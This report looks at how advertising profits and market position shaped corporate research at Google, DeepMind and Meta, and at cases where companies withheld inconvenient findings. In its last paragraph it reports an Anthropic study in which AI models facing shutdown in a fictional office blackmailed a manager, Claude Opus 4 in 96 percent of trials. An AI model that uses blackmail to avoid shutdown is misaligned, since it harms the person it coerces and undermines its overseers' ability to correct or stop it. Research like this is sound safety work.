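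Evidence from competition law is slightly more relevant. *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation* used patent records from companies in 68 countries between 1991 and 2015. Where the laws were stricter, companies took out more patents of their own, and these were more exploratory, a term researchers generally use for patents that draw on knowledge new to the company. This counts against the idea that competition limits companies to small improvements on what they already make. But countries that tighten competition laws may make other economic reforms at the same time, which could also affect patenting. Exploratory patents are also an imperfect measure of long-horizon research, because a company can explore an unfamiliar field and still expect a product within a few years.

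Far fewer studies count scientific papers or record basic research separately. In the interwar American data, competitive industries were associated with fewer papers, and Calderini and Garrone's telephone monopolies published less and patented more when they faced competition. If that pattern is general, a study of patents could find that competition had increased innovation even while long-horizon research was disappearing.

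## Google, DeepMind and Meta: advertising profits and AI research, 2004 to 2026

Spending on a long-horizon research programme can be hard to identify within a large company's R&D total. Google's is easier to follow because its London laboratory, DeepMind, files its own accounts. Google's history also helps separate the effect of funding from that of a secure market position. Bell Labs' history can't do this because AT&T lost its guaranteed funding and its secure position together, whereas Google's profits kept growing after serious competitors appeared.

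### Search profits and founders' votes

Google earns most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results. An extra search costs Google very little, so profits grew quickly as more people used its search engine. In 2021 it paid other companies $26.3 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which it could hardly have afforded unless each extra search brought in far more than it cost. In 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, with about 90 percent of the market.

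When Google went public in 2004, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept shares with ten votes each, while new investors got one vote per share. Two decades later the founders still had just over half the votes. Their letter in the 2004 prospectus warned investors that Google would fund projects with a 10 percent chance of earning a billion dollars. Such projects are worth $100 million each on average, before discounting for the wait, but nine out of ten will fail. Managers who can lose their jobs after a few failures have good reason to avoid them. Shareholders who can't outvote the founders have to accept lower returns, which gives the company more room to fund such projects.

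The letter also encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit Google. If every engineer did so, Google would need 125 engineers to do the regular work of 100. The best-known projects that began this way, including Google News, were products rather than science. The time was also never fully protected. The news site Quartz reported in 2013 that engineers now needed a manager's approval, although some Google engineers disputed this.

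Google Brain was much closer to research. The engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng started it in 2011 inside X, Google's laboratory for risky projects. They wanted to know whether neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values, would work better if they were much larger. In 2012 the team trained one on 16,000 processor cores, using unlabelled images from 10 million YouTube videos, and part of the network learned to respond to cats. Astro Teller, the head of X, later told the New York Times that Brain had produced about as much value for Google as all of X had cost. He had an interest in saying so, but Google did use neural networks widely in its products.

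Large technology companies had an advantage in AI research because computing power was expensive. Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, the largest technology companies published an estimated 44 more papers a year at each major AI conference than they would have otherwise. They averaged only 23 papers a year at computer science conferences generally. The study also cites an estimate that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero program cost $35 million to train, while the world's largest university robotics laboratory had an annual budget of $90 million.

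In 2015 Google's founders created a parent company, Alphabet, which began to report its more speculative businesses, including self-driving cars and research on ageing, separately from Google as "Other Bets". Other Bets lost $3.6 billion that year, according to Alphabet's annual report, and Alphabet's operating income after that loss was $19.4 billion. The loss therefore used up about 16 cents of every dollar of operating income from the rest of the company. In 2024 Other Bets lost $4.4 billion and Alphabet's operating income was $112.4 billion, so the figure fell to about 4 cents. The comparison is rough, because Alphabet moved DeepMind out of Other Bets in 2023 and the self-driving business had raised money from outside investors. But operating income had grown almost sixfold, so spending on distant ventures did not simply rise in line with profits.

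### DeepMind's accounts

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build machines with general intelligence. It had no product to sell. Investors, including Peter Thiel's venture capital firm Founders Fund, funded its first years. Thiel would soon argue that only monopoly profits let a business plan for the distant future. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that Google outbid Facebook.

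DeepMind was fairly cheap to run at first, with administrative expenses of £38.2 million in 2014 and £54.2 million in 2015 (DeepMind, 2016). Then its costs rose quickly, mainly because competitors wanted the same researchers. Staff and related costs more than doubled in 2016 to £104.7 million, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. DeepMind lost £94 million on income of £40 million that year, and £302 million on income of £54 million in 2017.

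| Year | Income from Alphabet companies, £ million | Administrative expenses, £ million | Profit or loss after tax, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 174 |

These figures come from DeepMind's yearly filings, up to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. The columns differ because of interest and tax.

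DeepMind covered its early losses partly by borrowing from its owner, Alphabet. At the end of 2018 it owed £1.04 billion due within a year, £883 million of it to Alphabet. During 2019 Google Ireland Holdings, another Alphabet company, waived a loan to DeepMind and the interest on it, in effect turning several years of lending into a grant. Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) puts the loan at £1.1 billion, more than DeepMind's losses for 2018 and 2019 combined.

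For Alphabet these were small sums. At the exchange rate Bloomberg used, the 2019 loss was about $647 million. Alphabet's operating income that year was $34.2 billion, so

$647 million / $34,200 million = 1.9 percent

Even this understates what Alphabet paid, because DeepMind's £266 million of income also came from Alphabet. A better measure is DeepMind's expenses of £717 million (about $974 million), which equaled 2.8 percent of Alphabet's operating income and 0.6 percent of its revenue. IBM probably spent about 0.65 percent of its revenue on its research division in 1982.

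DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, when its expenses rose by 9 percent and its income from other Alphabet companies tripled. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) cites an unnamed source who told CNBC that the profit could be "creative accounting", since Alphabet could set whatever price it liked for DeepMind's services. DeepMind did not comment. It received about 6 percent more than it spent in 2020. If Alphabet had paid on the same terms for the same research in 2019, DeepMind would have received about £760 million and made a small profit instead of losing £477 million.

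None of this is necessarily improper. DeepMind's accounts state that its service fees include a margin, and its auditors reviewed how the group sets such prices. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary likewise does research for its American parent, which pays its costs plus a margin. The subsidiary made £20.3 million after tax in 2025, while OpenAI as a whole had an operating loss of about $8 billion, even excluding non-cash costs. A profit at a subsidiary like this doesn't show that its research pays for itself. DeepMind paid a £175 million dividend in 2023, which returned some of the money to the group it came from.

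DeepMind's expenses are more informative, but they can also mislead. DeepMind attributes a 20 percent fall in 2024 to lower charges from other Alphabet companies, which employ its staff, so the fall may not reflect a cut in research. The accounts also cover only the British company, and after 2023 many people in the wider Google DeepMind organization worked elsewhere.

TechTalks compared DeepMind with Bell Labs, and both relied on payments from companies in their own corporate groups. But DeepMind had no equivalent of AT&T's license fee and depended on whatever Alphabet chose to pay. Its accounts include a written assurance of support from Google for at least twelve months. Auditors often want such a letter when a subsidiary depends on its parent, so the twelve-month term doesn't mean Google was planning only a year ahead. TechTalks warned in 2021 that having Alphabet as its only customer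 could push DeepMind toward research that made money quickly.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known scientific result, helped people who had paid nothing for it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It first finds similar chains in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines many such clues to estimate where each part of the chain lies.

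DeepMind built the first version of AlphaFold in 2018 and trained it on about 150,000 proteins of known structure, according to Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner*. Scientists, many of them publicly funded, had spent decades determining and sharing those structures. As at Xerox PARC, a rich company added the last stage to a large body of work that others had funded.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 easily won a contest to predict protein structures that scientists had found but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind published the method and the code in 2021, and a year later it put predictions for some 200 million proteins online for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, an American biochemist. A DeepMind spokesperson quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind is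 still losing money, but it’s doing great work* said the company had laid the foundations for this work in 2019, the year of its largest loss.

A drug company can save a year of laboratory work by looking up a protein in the AlphaFold database, and it pays Alphabet nothing. Nelson expected such spillovers to discourage private firms from funding basic research. DeepMind may have accepted this one because the work brought prestige and helped it recruit, and because a protein database does not help anyone compete with Google Search. But it did not give away all of its work. In 2021 Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it at first withheld the code and offered only a web service that barred commercial use. It released the code to academics six months later, after many scientists had complained.

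AlphaFold also required less patience than Bell Labs' longest-term research. The project took only about four years to produce its 2020 result. The commercial payoff will take longer, since a new drug often needs a decade or more of development, and Isomorphic has raised money from outside investors to help fund that work.

### The transformer

In 2017 eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published a paper that helped Google's direct competitors far more than AlphaFold did. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) described the transformer, a new kind of neural network for translating text. Many earlier systems read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once.

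For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then computes

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ gives a score for how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In a sentence about the bank of a river, for example, the query for "bank" might give "river" a weight of 0.6. The network would then take 60 percent of its updated description of "bank" from the value for "river". Because it can make all of these comparisons at once, the transformer suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, and this allowed researchers to train much larger models.

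The paper's largest model took three and a half days to train on eight processors, or 672 processor-hours. Many universities could have afforded that. Google's money mattered more for the researchers' salaries and the many attempts before the final run.

OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, used the transformer for its first GPT language model in 2018. In late 2022 it released ChatGPT, which soon had more than 100 million users. OpenAI could afford this because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, so another dominant company's profits helped pay for the challenge to Google. Just as Google's research helped OpenAI, IBM's published papers had helped Oracle build a database and sell it before IBM did.

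Google did benefit from the transformer, and by 2019 it was using a transformer model to interpret searches. It also built a chatbot, LaMDA, which it described in 2021 but did not release to the public. Arrow's replacement effect offers one explanation, because people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an advertisement. Google had other reasons too. According to CNBC, Dean told staff in late 2022 that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. The company had also already had a public dispute with its ethics researchers over the risks of language models.

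The patent Google obtained on the transformer in 2019 did not stop competitors from openly using the design. All eight authors eventually left the company. One of them, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024 as part of a deal with his start-up. The Wall Street Journal valued the deal at about $2.7 billion, compared with DeepMind's total expenses of about $1.7 billion in 2021.

### High profits and a threatened position

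ChatGPT offered an unusually good chance to find out what Google's research depended on. Alphabet's operating income rose from $74.8 billion in 2022 to $112.4 billion in 2024, and its operating margin rose from 26 to 32 percent. Its European advertising business also kept growing. The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026) reports that turnover at Google's main Irish subsidiary rose almost 10 percent in 2025, to €95.1 billion, helped by more searches. The danger to Google was therefore mostly in the future.

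If research depended on spare cash, it should have continued much as before. If it depended on the companies' ability to capture the benefits, they should have cut or kept secret the work that competitors could use. If it depended on a secure market position, they should have cut the longest-term projects first.

Alphabet's total R&D spending fits the spare-cash explanation. It rose from $39.5 billion in 2022 to $49.3 billion in 2024, and was 14 percent of revenue in both years. But the total includes spending on all the engineers who work on existing products.

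In April 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Hassabis. The new organization, Google DeepMind, took on the development of Gemini, a family of large language models meant to compete with OpenAI's. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) states that the merger had no impact on the British company's operations during 2023, but its description of the company differs from the previous year's. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), the mission was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity", and the business was research on machine learning. In the 2024 report, the mission was to build AI responsibly and improve billions of people's lives, and the business was developing AI systems. Mission statements are weak evidence of what researchers do, but the change is consistent with the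 move toward products.

Some long-term projects ended while profits were high. In early 2023 Alphabet closed Everyday Robots, which had spent years trying to build general-purpose helper robots, and moved some of the project's staff and technology to Google's research groups. The timing makes it hard to tell whether Alphabet was reacting to the threat from ChatGPT or just cutting costs. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, the investment fund TCI had published a letter urging Alphabet to cut jobs and reduce the losses in Other Bets, and Alphabet laid off 12,000 people in January 2023. Alphabet was free to ignore TCI, which couldn't outvote the founders.

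The change in publishing has a clearer link to competition. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Dean had told Google's researchers the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported further limits at Google DeepMind, citing current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically important had to wait six months, and other papers had to pass more reviewers. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper under the new rules. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and contributing to the wider research community.

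### Meta's research group

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also earns most of its revenue from advertising, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes. In 2013 the company hired the computer scientist Yann LeCun to set up FAIR, a laboratory for fundamental AI research. The group published widely and gave away much of its software, including PyTorch, a set of tools for building neural networks that became a standard in universities and at rival companies.

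Meta's operating income fell by 38 percent in 2022, from $46.8 billion to $28.9 billion, and it announced more than 20,000 job cuts over the following months. Its first notable research cut came in 2023, when it disbanded a team of about a dozen people who had used a language model to predict the shapes of more than 600 million proteins. The Financial Times reported the decision as part of a move toward commercial AI. Meta could still have afforded the team, though having less spare cash might explain the cut. Some of the scientists started EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024.

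Meta made later cuts when it had far more money, with operating income reaching $69.4 billion in 2024. In June 2025 it agreed to pay about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new AI division. That October it cut about 600 jobs from the division. The cuts affected FAIR along with product and infrastructure teams, but spared a new group of highly paid recruits who were building Meta's next large models. Meta said smaller teams would make decisions faster. It did not publish the number of jobs lost at FAIR, so it is uncertain how much fundamental research was reduced. LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company.

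Founder control gave research at Meta only limited protection. Zuckerberg was willing to spend money on distant goals. Meta's virtual-reality division lost $17.7 billion in 2024, many times what most corporate laboratories have ever cost. His voting power let him ignore shareholders who disliked this spending, but it also let him move resources away from FAIR when he decided that something else was more urgent.

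### Less research or more secrecy

A laboratory that publishes fewer papers may be doing less long-horizon research or withholding more of its results, and counting papers can't show which.

The evidence for secrecy is strongest at DeepMind, because a six-month delay in publishing makes sense only for research that the company has done and expects to be useful. DeepMind mainly limited publication on generative AI, where a competitor could use a result against Google within months, and continued to publish research in biology, weather forecasting and mathematics. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, describes a December 2025 agreement focused on science and clean energy, which includes plans for DeepMind's first automated research laboratory in Britain. Google was thus still publishing science that its competitors could do little with, much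 as it had with AlphaFold.

There is also evidence that some long-horizon research actually shrank. Former employees told the Financial Times that projects to improve Gemini increasingly got priority for data and computing power. A researcher with an unusual idea may keep their salary but lose access to the machines needed to test it, and this loss would not appear in the company's accounts or staff list. Meta's layoffs are harder to explain as secrecy, since a company that wanted to hide FAIR's results would have kept the researchers. DeepMind's academic donations and sponsorships also fell from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024, although these are small sums that had varied before.

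Over time, secrecy alone can reduce research. The biologists Scott Stern studied accepted lower pay for scientific freedom, including the chance to publish, and one DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a career killer. A laboratory that stops publishing has to pay such researchers more or replace them with people who care less about open science.

Google seems to have kept most of its science, withheld much of the work closest to its competitors' products and shifted more of its effort toward Gemini. Meta cut fundamental research more openly. Spare cash doesn't explain either company's choices well, because both were earning record profits when they made most of them. Google's choices best fit an explanation based on its ability to capture the benefits of research. The cuts at Meta and the end of Everyday Robots look more like responses to a loss of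 security. Some electric utilities had reacted similarly in the 1990s, cutting research before losing any customers to competitors.

Spare cash may still have mattered, because AI became so expensive that even these companies had to choose what to fund. Banker's *Google планира да удвои разходите си за технологии за изкуствен интелект* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. This was well above the $112.4 billion of operating income Alphabet earned in 2024. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected most of the spending to go to Google DeepMind and cloud computing. Much of the equipment will serve customers or train the next Gemini models, so a small research programme must compete with Gemini for processors.

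### Investors as another source of money

Researchers who left these companies often found others willing to pay for long-horizon research. The Economist counted 29 research-first start-ups, or "neolabs", founded over two years, according to Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Together they raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published code.

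The largest of them, Safe Superintelligence, had hardly any revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly the chief scientist at OpenAI, founded it in June 2024. It had raised $8 billion by late 2026, $5 billion of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, and its website named a safe superintelligence as its only product. If The Economist's total includes all of this money, the other 28 companies raised an average of about $540 million each. That is still much more than DeepMind's expenses for 2014 and 2015 combined, which were £92 million.

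Several of the founders had worked in laboratories funded by advertising. David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on learning by trial and error, started Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025. It raised $1.1 billion within months, at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to 許 in *歐洲最大種子輪！前DeepMind核心研究員新創 完成11億美元融資 估值飆破50億美元*. Silver wants to build systems that learn from their own experience, while most leading models learn first from human text. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1 billion in March 2026. He had long argued that language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so Meta had little reason to prioritize his ideas while it was spending so heavily on such models.

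These companies are strong evidence against the claim that only monopolies can fund long-term research. Nelson and Arrow both gave reasons why outsiders would hesitate to finance a project they couldn't judge, yet investors put billions of dollars into companies with no product and sometimes no published work. DeepMind, too, started with investors' money. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen found that young technology companies in the 1990s also paid for much of their research by selling shares.

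But some of the new money came from dominant companies. Nvidia, which supplied most of the chips for training AI, invested in both Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence. Google invested in Ineffable too, so it was still funding a former employee's long-horizon research, but now as one of several part-owners. The British government's Sovereign AI Fund also backed Ineffable.

Investors may also be less patient than the sums suggest. A venture capital fund usually has to return its clients' money within about ten years. Its managers can fund a fifteen-year project if they expect to sell their shares after five years, at a higher price, to another investor who believes in it. This works as long as new investors keep arriving. If they stop, a neolab has no advertising business to support it, and a company with one research direction and no customers can cut little except research.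 DeepMind faced the same risk when it was four years old, and its founders sold it to Google.

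## When laboratories found things that threatened the core business

A company that can afford a research laboratory may still dislike what it finds. People call the company's reaction "suppression", but the word covers four different acts:

- not developing a finding into a product
- not publishing it
- ending the research
- telling the public something that the research contradicts

Companies often do the first three for ordinary reasons. Most inventions never become products, and many projects stop because the money runs out or the method fails. Proving that a company was hiding something therefore requires internal documents or testimony. Public contradiction is easier to establish, because anyone with both sets of statements can compare them.

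### Magnetic recording at AT&T

In early 1935 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a machine in his office, about six feet tall, that answered his telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. AT&T did not sell it. Hardly anyone outside the company knew about the work until the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives. An essay in Communications of the ACM describes what Clark found there and in the company's memoranda.

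AT&T's managers feared that people would use the telephone much less if they knew somebody could record them. Businesspeople might worry that a recorded conversation would undermine a written contract. By one estimate, about two thirds of calls were obscene or ethically dubious, and managers expected recording to scare those callers away.

The managers misjudged their customers, but their caution made some commercial sense. Suppose a telephone company earns $1 billion a year from calls and could earn $20 million from answering machines. If the machines reduce its earnings from calls by more than 2 percent, the company earns less overall. This is an extreme form of the replacement effect, because AT&T expected answering machines to destroy profits from calls without attracting the same customers.

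According to the essay, AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic tape. Gizmodo quotes a narrower claim from Clark, who wrote that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from developing it. In both accounts, AT&T did not develop the finding and kept it quiet.

The length of the delay depends on which event marks its end. Magnetic tape reached the United States from Germany after the Second World War, about ten years after Hickman's machine. The first magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953 but did not become common until the 1980s. AT&T's decision in the 1930s can't explain all of those later decades, since the company also restricted other companies' equipment on its network until 1968. That control made its refusal effective because, although AT&T could not stop German engineers from developing tape,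 it could keep an American company from connecting a recorder to a customer's line.

Bell Labs invented Hickman's machine, and the managers refused to sell it. This contradicts the essay's conclusion that Bell Labs could never originate a technology that threatened the Bell System. The essay's longer list of technologies that AT&T suppressed or failed to market, including fibre optics and mobile telephones, also mixes cases of deliberate refusal with cases where AT&T was slow because it was a regulated company that replaced its equipment every few decades.

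### Climate research at Exxon

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the oil company's management committee on the warming that carbon dioxide would cause. Exxon then began its own research, fitting a tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea and building climate models with academics. InsideClimate News, which uncovered many of the internal documents in 2015, reported that the programme shrank in the early 1980s, when oil prices were falling and Exxon was cutting staff and research generally. The tanker project ended in 1982.

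The wider cuts make it hard to treat the end of Exxon's tanker project as suppression, and a smaller group kept modelling the climate. The company's scientists also published their research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by them. Twelve of the 104 contained usable projections of future temperature, and five of those twelve were peer-reviewed.

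The study compared 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003, with the warming that followed. Exxon's scientists had modelled 12 of them and taken the others from outside work. A projection can get the temperature wrong because its authors misjudged future emissions, even if they understood the climate well. The study therefore ran a second test, which asks how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of extra heat trapped in the atmosphere:

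implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Forcing is the extra heat in watts per square metre, and doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7. If the forcing rises by 2 watts per square metre and the temperature by 1°C, this implies that a doubling would warm the planet by 1.85°C.

| Test | All 16 projections | Counting each graph or table once |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature over time | 10 of 16 consistent (63%) | 10 of 12 consistent (83%) |
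| Temperature relative to forcing | 12 of 16 consistent (75%) | 9 of 12 consistent (75%) |

"Consistent" means that the statistical uncertainty allows for no difference between the projection and the observations. This favours vague projections, because wide error bars are easier to satisfy, so the study also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of a forecast of no warming)

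Exxon's projections scored an average of 67 percent on both tests, compared with 69 percent for 18 academic and government models. A score of 67 percent means a projection had a third of the error of a no-warming forecast, such as missing by 0.3°C when the planet warms by 0.9°C. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the outside models averaged 0.19°C.

Exxon's public statements differed from its internal research. A 1988 internal memo proposed emphasizing the uncertainty in the science. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on completely unproven models or sheer speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough for anybody to really know how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's own 1982 projection implied that the higher concentration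 would cause 1.3°C more warming.

ExxonMobil replied in 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. It has also argued that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists and that its critics quote selectively from its documents. It cites a 2019 ruling in its favour by a New York judge, but that case concerned what Exxon had told investors about the future costs of climate regulation.

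The lead researcher, Geoffrey Supran, called the findings "the nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's defence, according to the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*. That is a little strong, because nobody in 1982 could be sure which projections would turn out right, and an executive can honestly doubt a model that later proves accurate. But the company's own error bars ruled out zero human-caused warming, and its scientists never told managers that the question was open. Supran and colleagues disclose that he and Oreskes had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and that the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work. But others can check the calculations, which use public documents and temperature records.

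### Nicotine research at Philip Morris

The cigarette company Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to study how nicotine affects the brain and to look for a substitute less harmful to the heart. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele let rats press a lever to receive nicotine through a tube in a vein. The rats pressed it more for nicotine than for salt water, a standard sign that an animal finds a drug rewarding.

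A scientific journal accepted a paper on the work in 1983, but Philip Morris had DeNoble withdraw it and closed his laboratory the next year. Internal documents that came out later show that the company's lawyers had worried such research could hurt its defence in lawsuits. In April 1994, the head of Philip Morris's American cigarette business, testifying alongside six other tobacco executives, told Congress that he did not believe nicotine was addictive. DeNoble and Mele testified two weeks later.

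Philip Morris answered that the experiments did not show addiction, because the rats had no withdrawal symptoms when the nicotine stopped. That is a fair limit on what the study proved, but not a reason to withhold the paper from a journal whose reviewers could have judged it. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the company had suppressed the research, and DeNoble and Mele finally published the study that year. This is a clearer case than Exxon's because the company withheld the finding, ended the research and publicly denied what the work suggested.

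### Meta's study of people who left Facebook

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, ran a study named Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. US school districts suing Meta quoted the company's documents in court filings that became public in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the districts' central claim, that Meta shut the research down after finding causal evidence of harm.

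Meta employees disagreed about the result. Some rejected the view that bad press about the company had influenced the participants, according to Fast Company. The American Bazaar reports that one researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies had done.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Project Mercury was a pilot to find out whether a new design could overcome "expectation effects". According to his statement in Legal Reader, the study stopped because the design could not. The problem is real, because participants know they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But Meta could have published the result with that warning.

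Meta did not block all research of this kind. In 2025, economists who had worked with the company published a much larger experiment from the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt slightly better than people who left for one, by about 0.06 standard deviations. The study's release may mean that outside researchers with agreed publication rights can publish findings when employees can't.

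The suit alleges that Meta lied to Congress about what it knew. A trial in the first school-district case might have tested the evidence, but Meta and the other defendants settled in May 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to the Associated Press' *Meta settles social media addiction case brought by rural Kentucky school district* (2026). About 1,200 similar cases remained. In March, a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design and awarded a young woman about $6 million. That verdict concerned design, so it doesn't establish why Meta ended Project Mercury.

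A separate case brought by 29 states produced better evidence that the company had publicly contradicted its internal findings. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified that young users had harmful experiences at rates well above those the company disclosed. The states also confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, over his promotion of the "Take a Break" feature. An internal document showed that 1.8 percent of teenagers used it, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. AFP's *Meta agrees to pay $16.7 billion settlement to US states* (2026) reports that Mosseri admitted promoting new safety tools without disclosing how few people adopted them in early tests.

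Meta settled with the states in August 2026, during the trial. It agreed to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, according to the law firm Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement leaves the school districts' claims open. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

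### Disputes over papers at Google and OpenAI

In late 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper or take the Google employees' names off it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that large language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from huge and poorly documented collections of text, and produced fluent writing without understanding it. Google already used such models in its search engine. Gebru set conditions for agreeing and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, while she said the company had fired her.

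Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper did not meet the company's standards. He objected that it ignored newer work on reducing energy use and bias, and that the team had submitted it a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Reviewers often object to missing citations, and the usual remedy is to add them. Reuters then reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. Google fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files.

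Google tried to hold the paper back, but it appeared in March 2021, and the dispute made it far better known than it would otherwise have been. Its argument relied mostly on published research, so Google had no secret result to hide. DeepMind later limited publishing too, but mainly to keep useful methods from competitors.

The dispute at OpenAI concerns research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, a summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that in a farewell message he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Unnamed sources told WIRED that the company had become more guarded about releasing negative findings, such as evidence that AI might replace some jobs. At least one other member of his team had left.

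Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company had to develop solutions as well as identify problems, because it was the one deploying the technology. DigiconAsia also reports that the head of the economics team worked under Chris Lehane, who directed OpenAI's lobbying. That arrangement is concerning even if Lehane never blocked a paper, because researchers know which findings would make their manager's work harder.

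One earlier complaint came from Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI. He left in October 2024, partly "to have more freedom to publish", as he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded his team and moved the team's economists under the new chief economist.

OpenAI has continued to publish research on how AI affects jobs. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganization, growth or little change. *Work at the Frontier*, a later study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. In June 2026 the company also announced funding for outside economists, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study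 AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. But the first study appeared under "Global Affairs" on OpenAI's website and stressed that early evidence showed no simple pattern of job losses, and one would expect OpenAI to publish reassuring results whether or not the allegation is true. A withheld paper would be much better evidence, but none has surfaced at OpenAI, although one did at Google.

### Damaging findings that AI companies published

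AI companies have also published unflattering research about their own products. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office where a manager planned to shut the AI system down. The model could read emails revealing that the manager was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, blackmailed the manager in 96 percent of trials.

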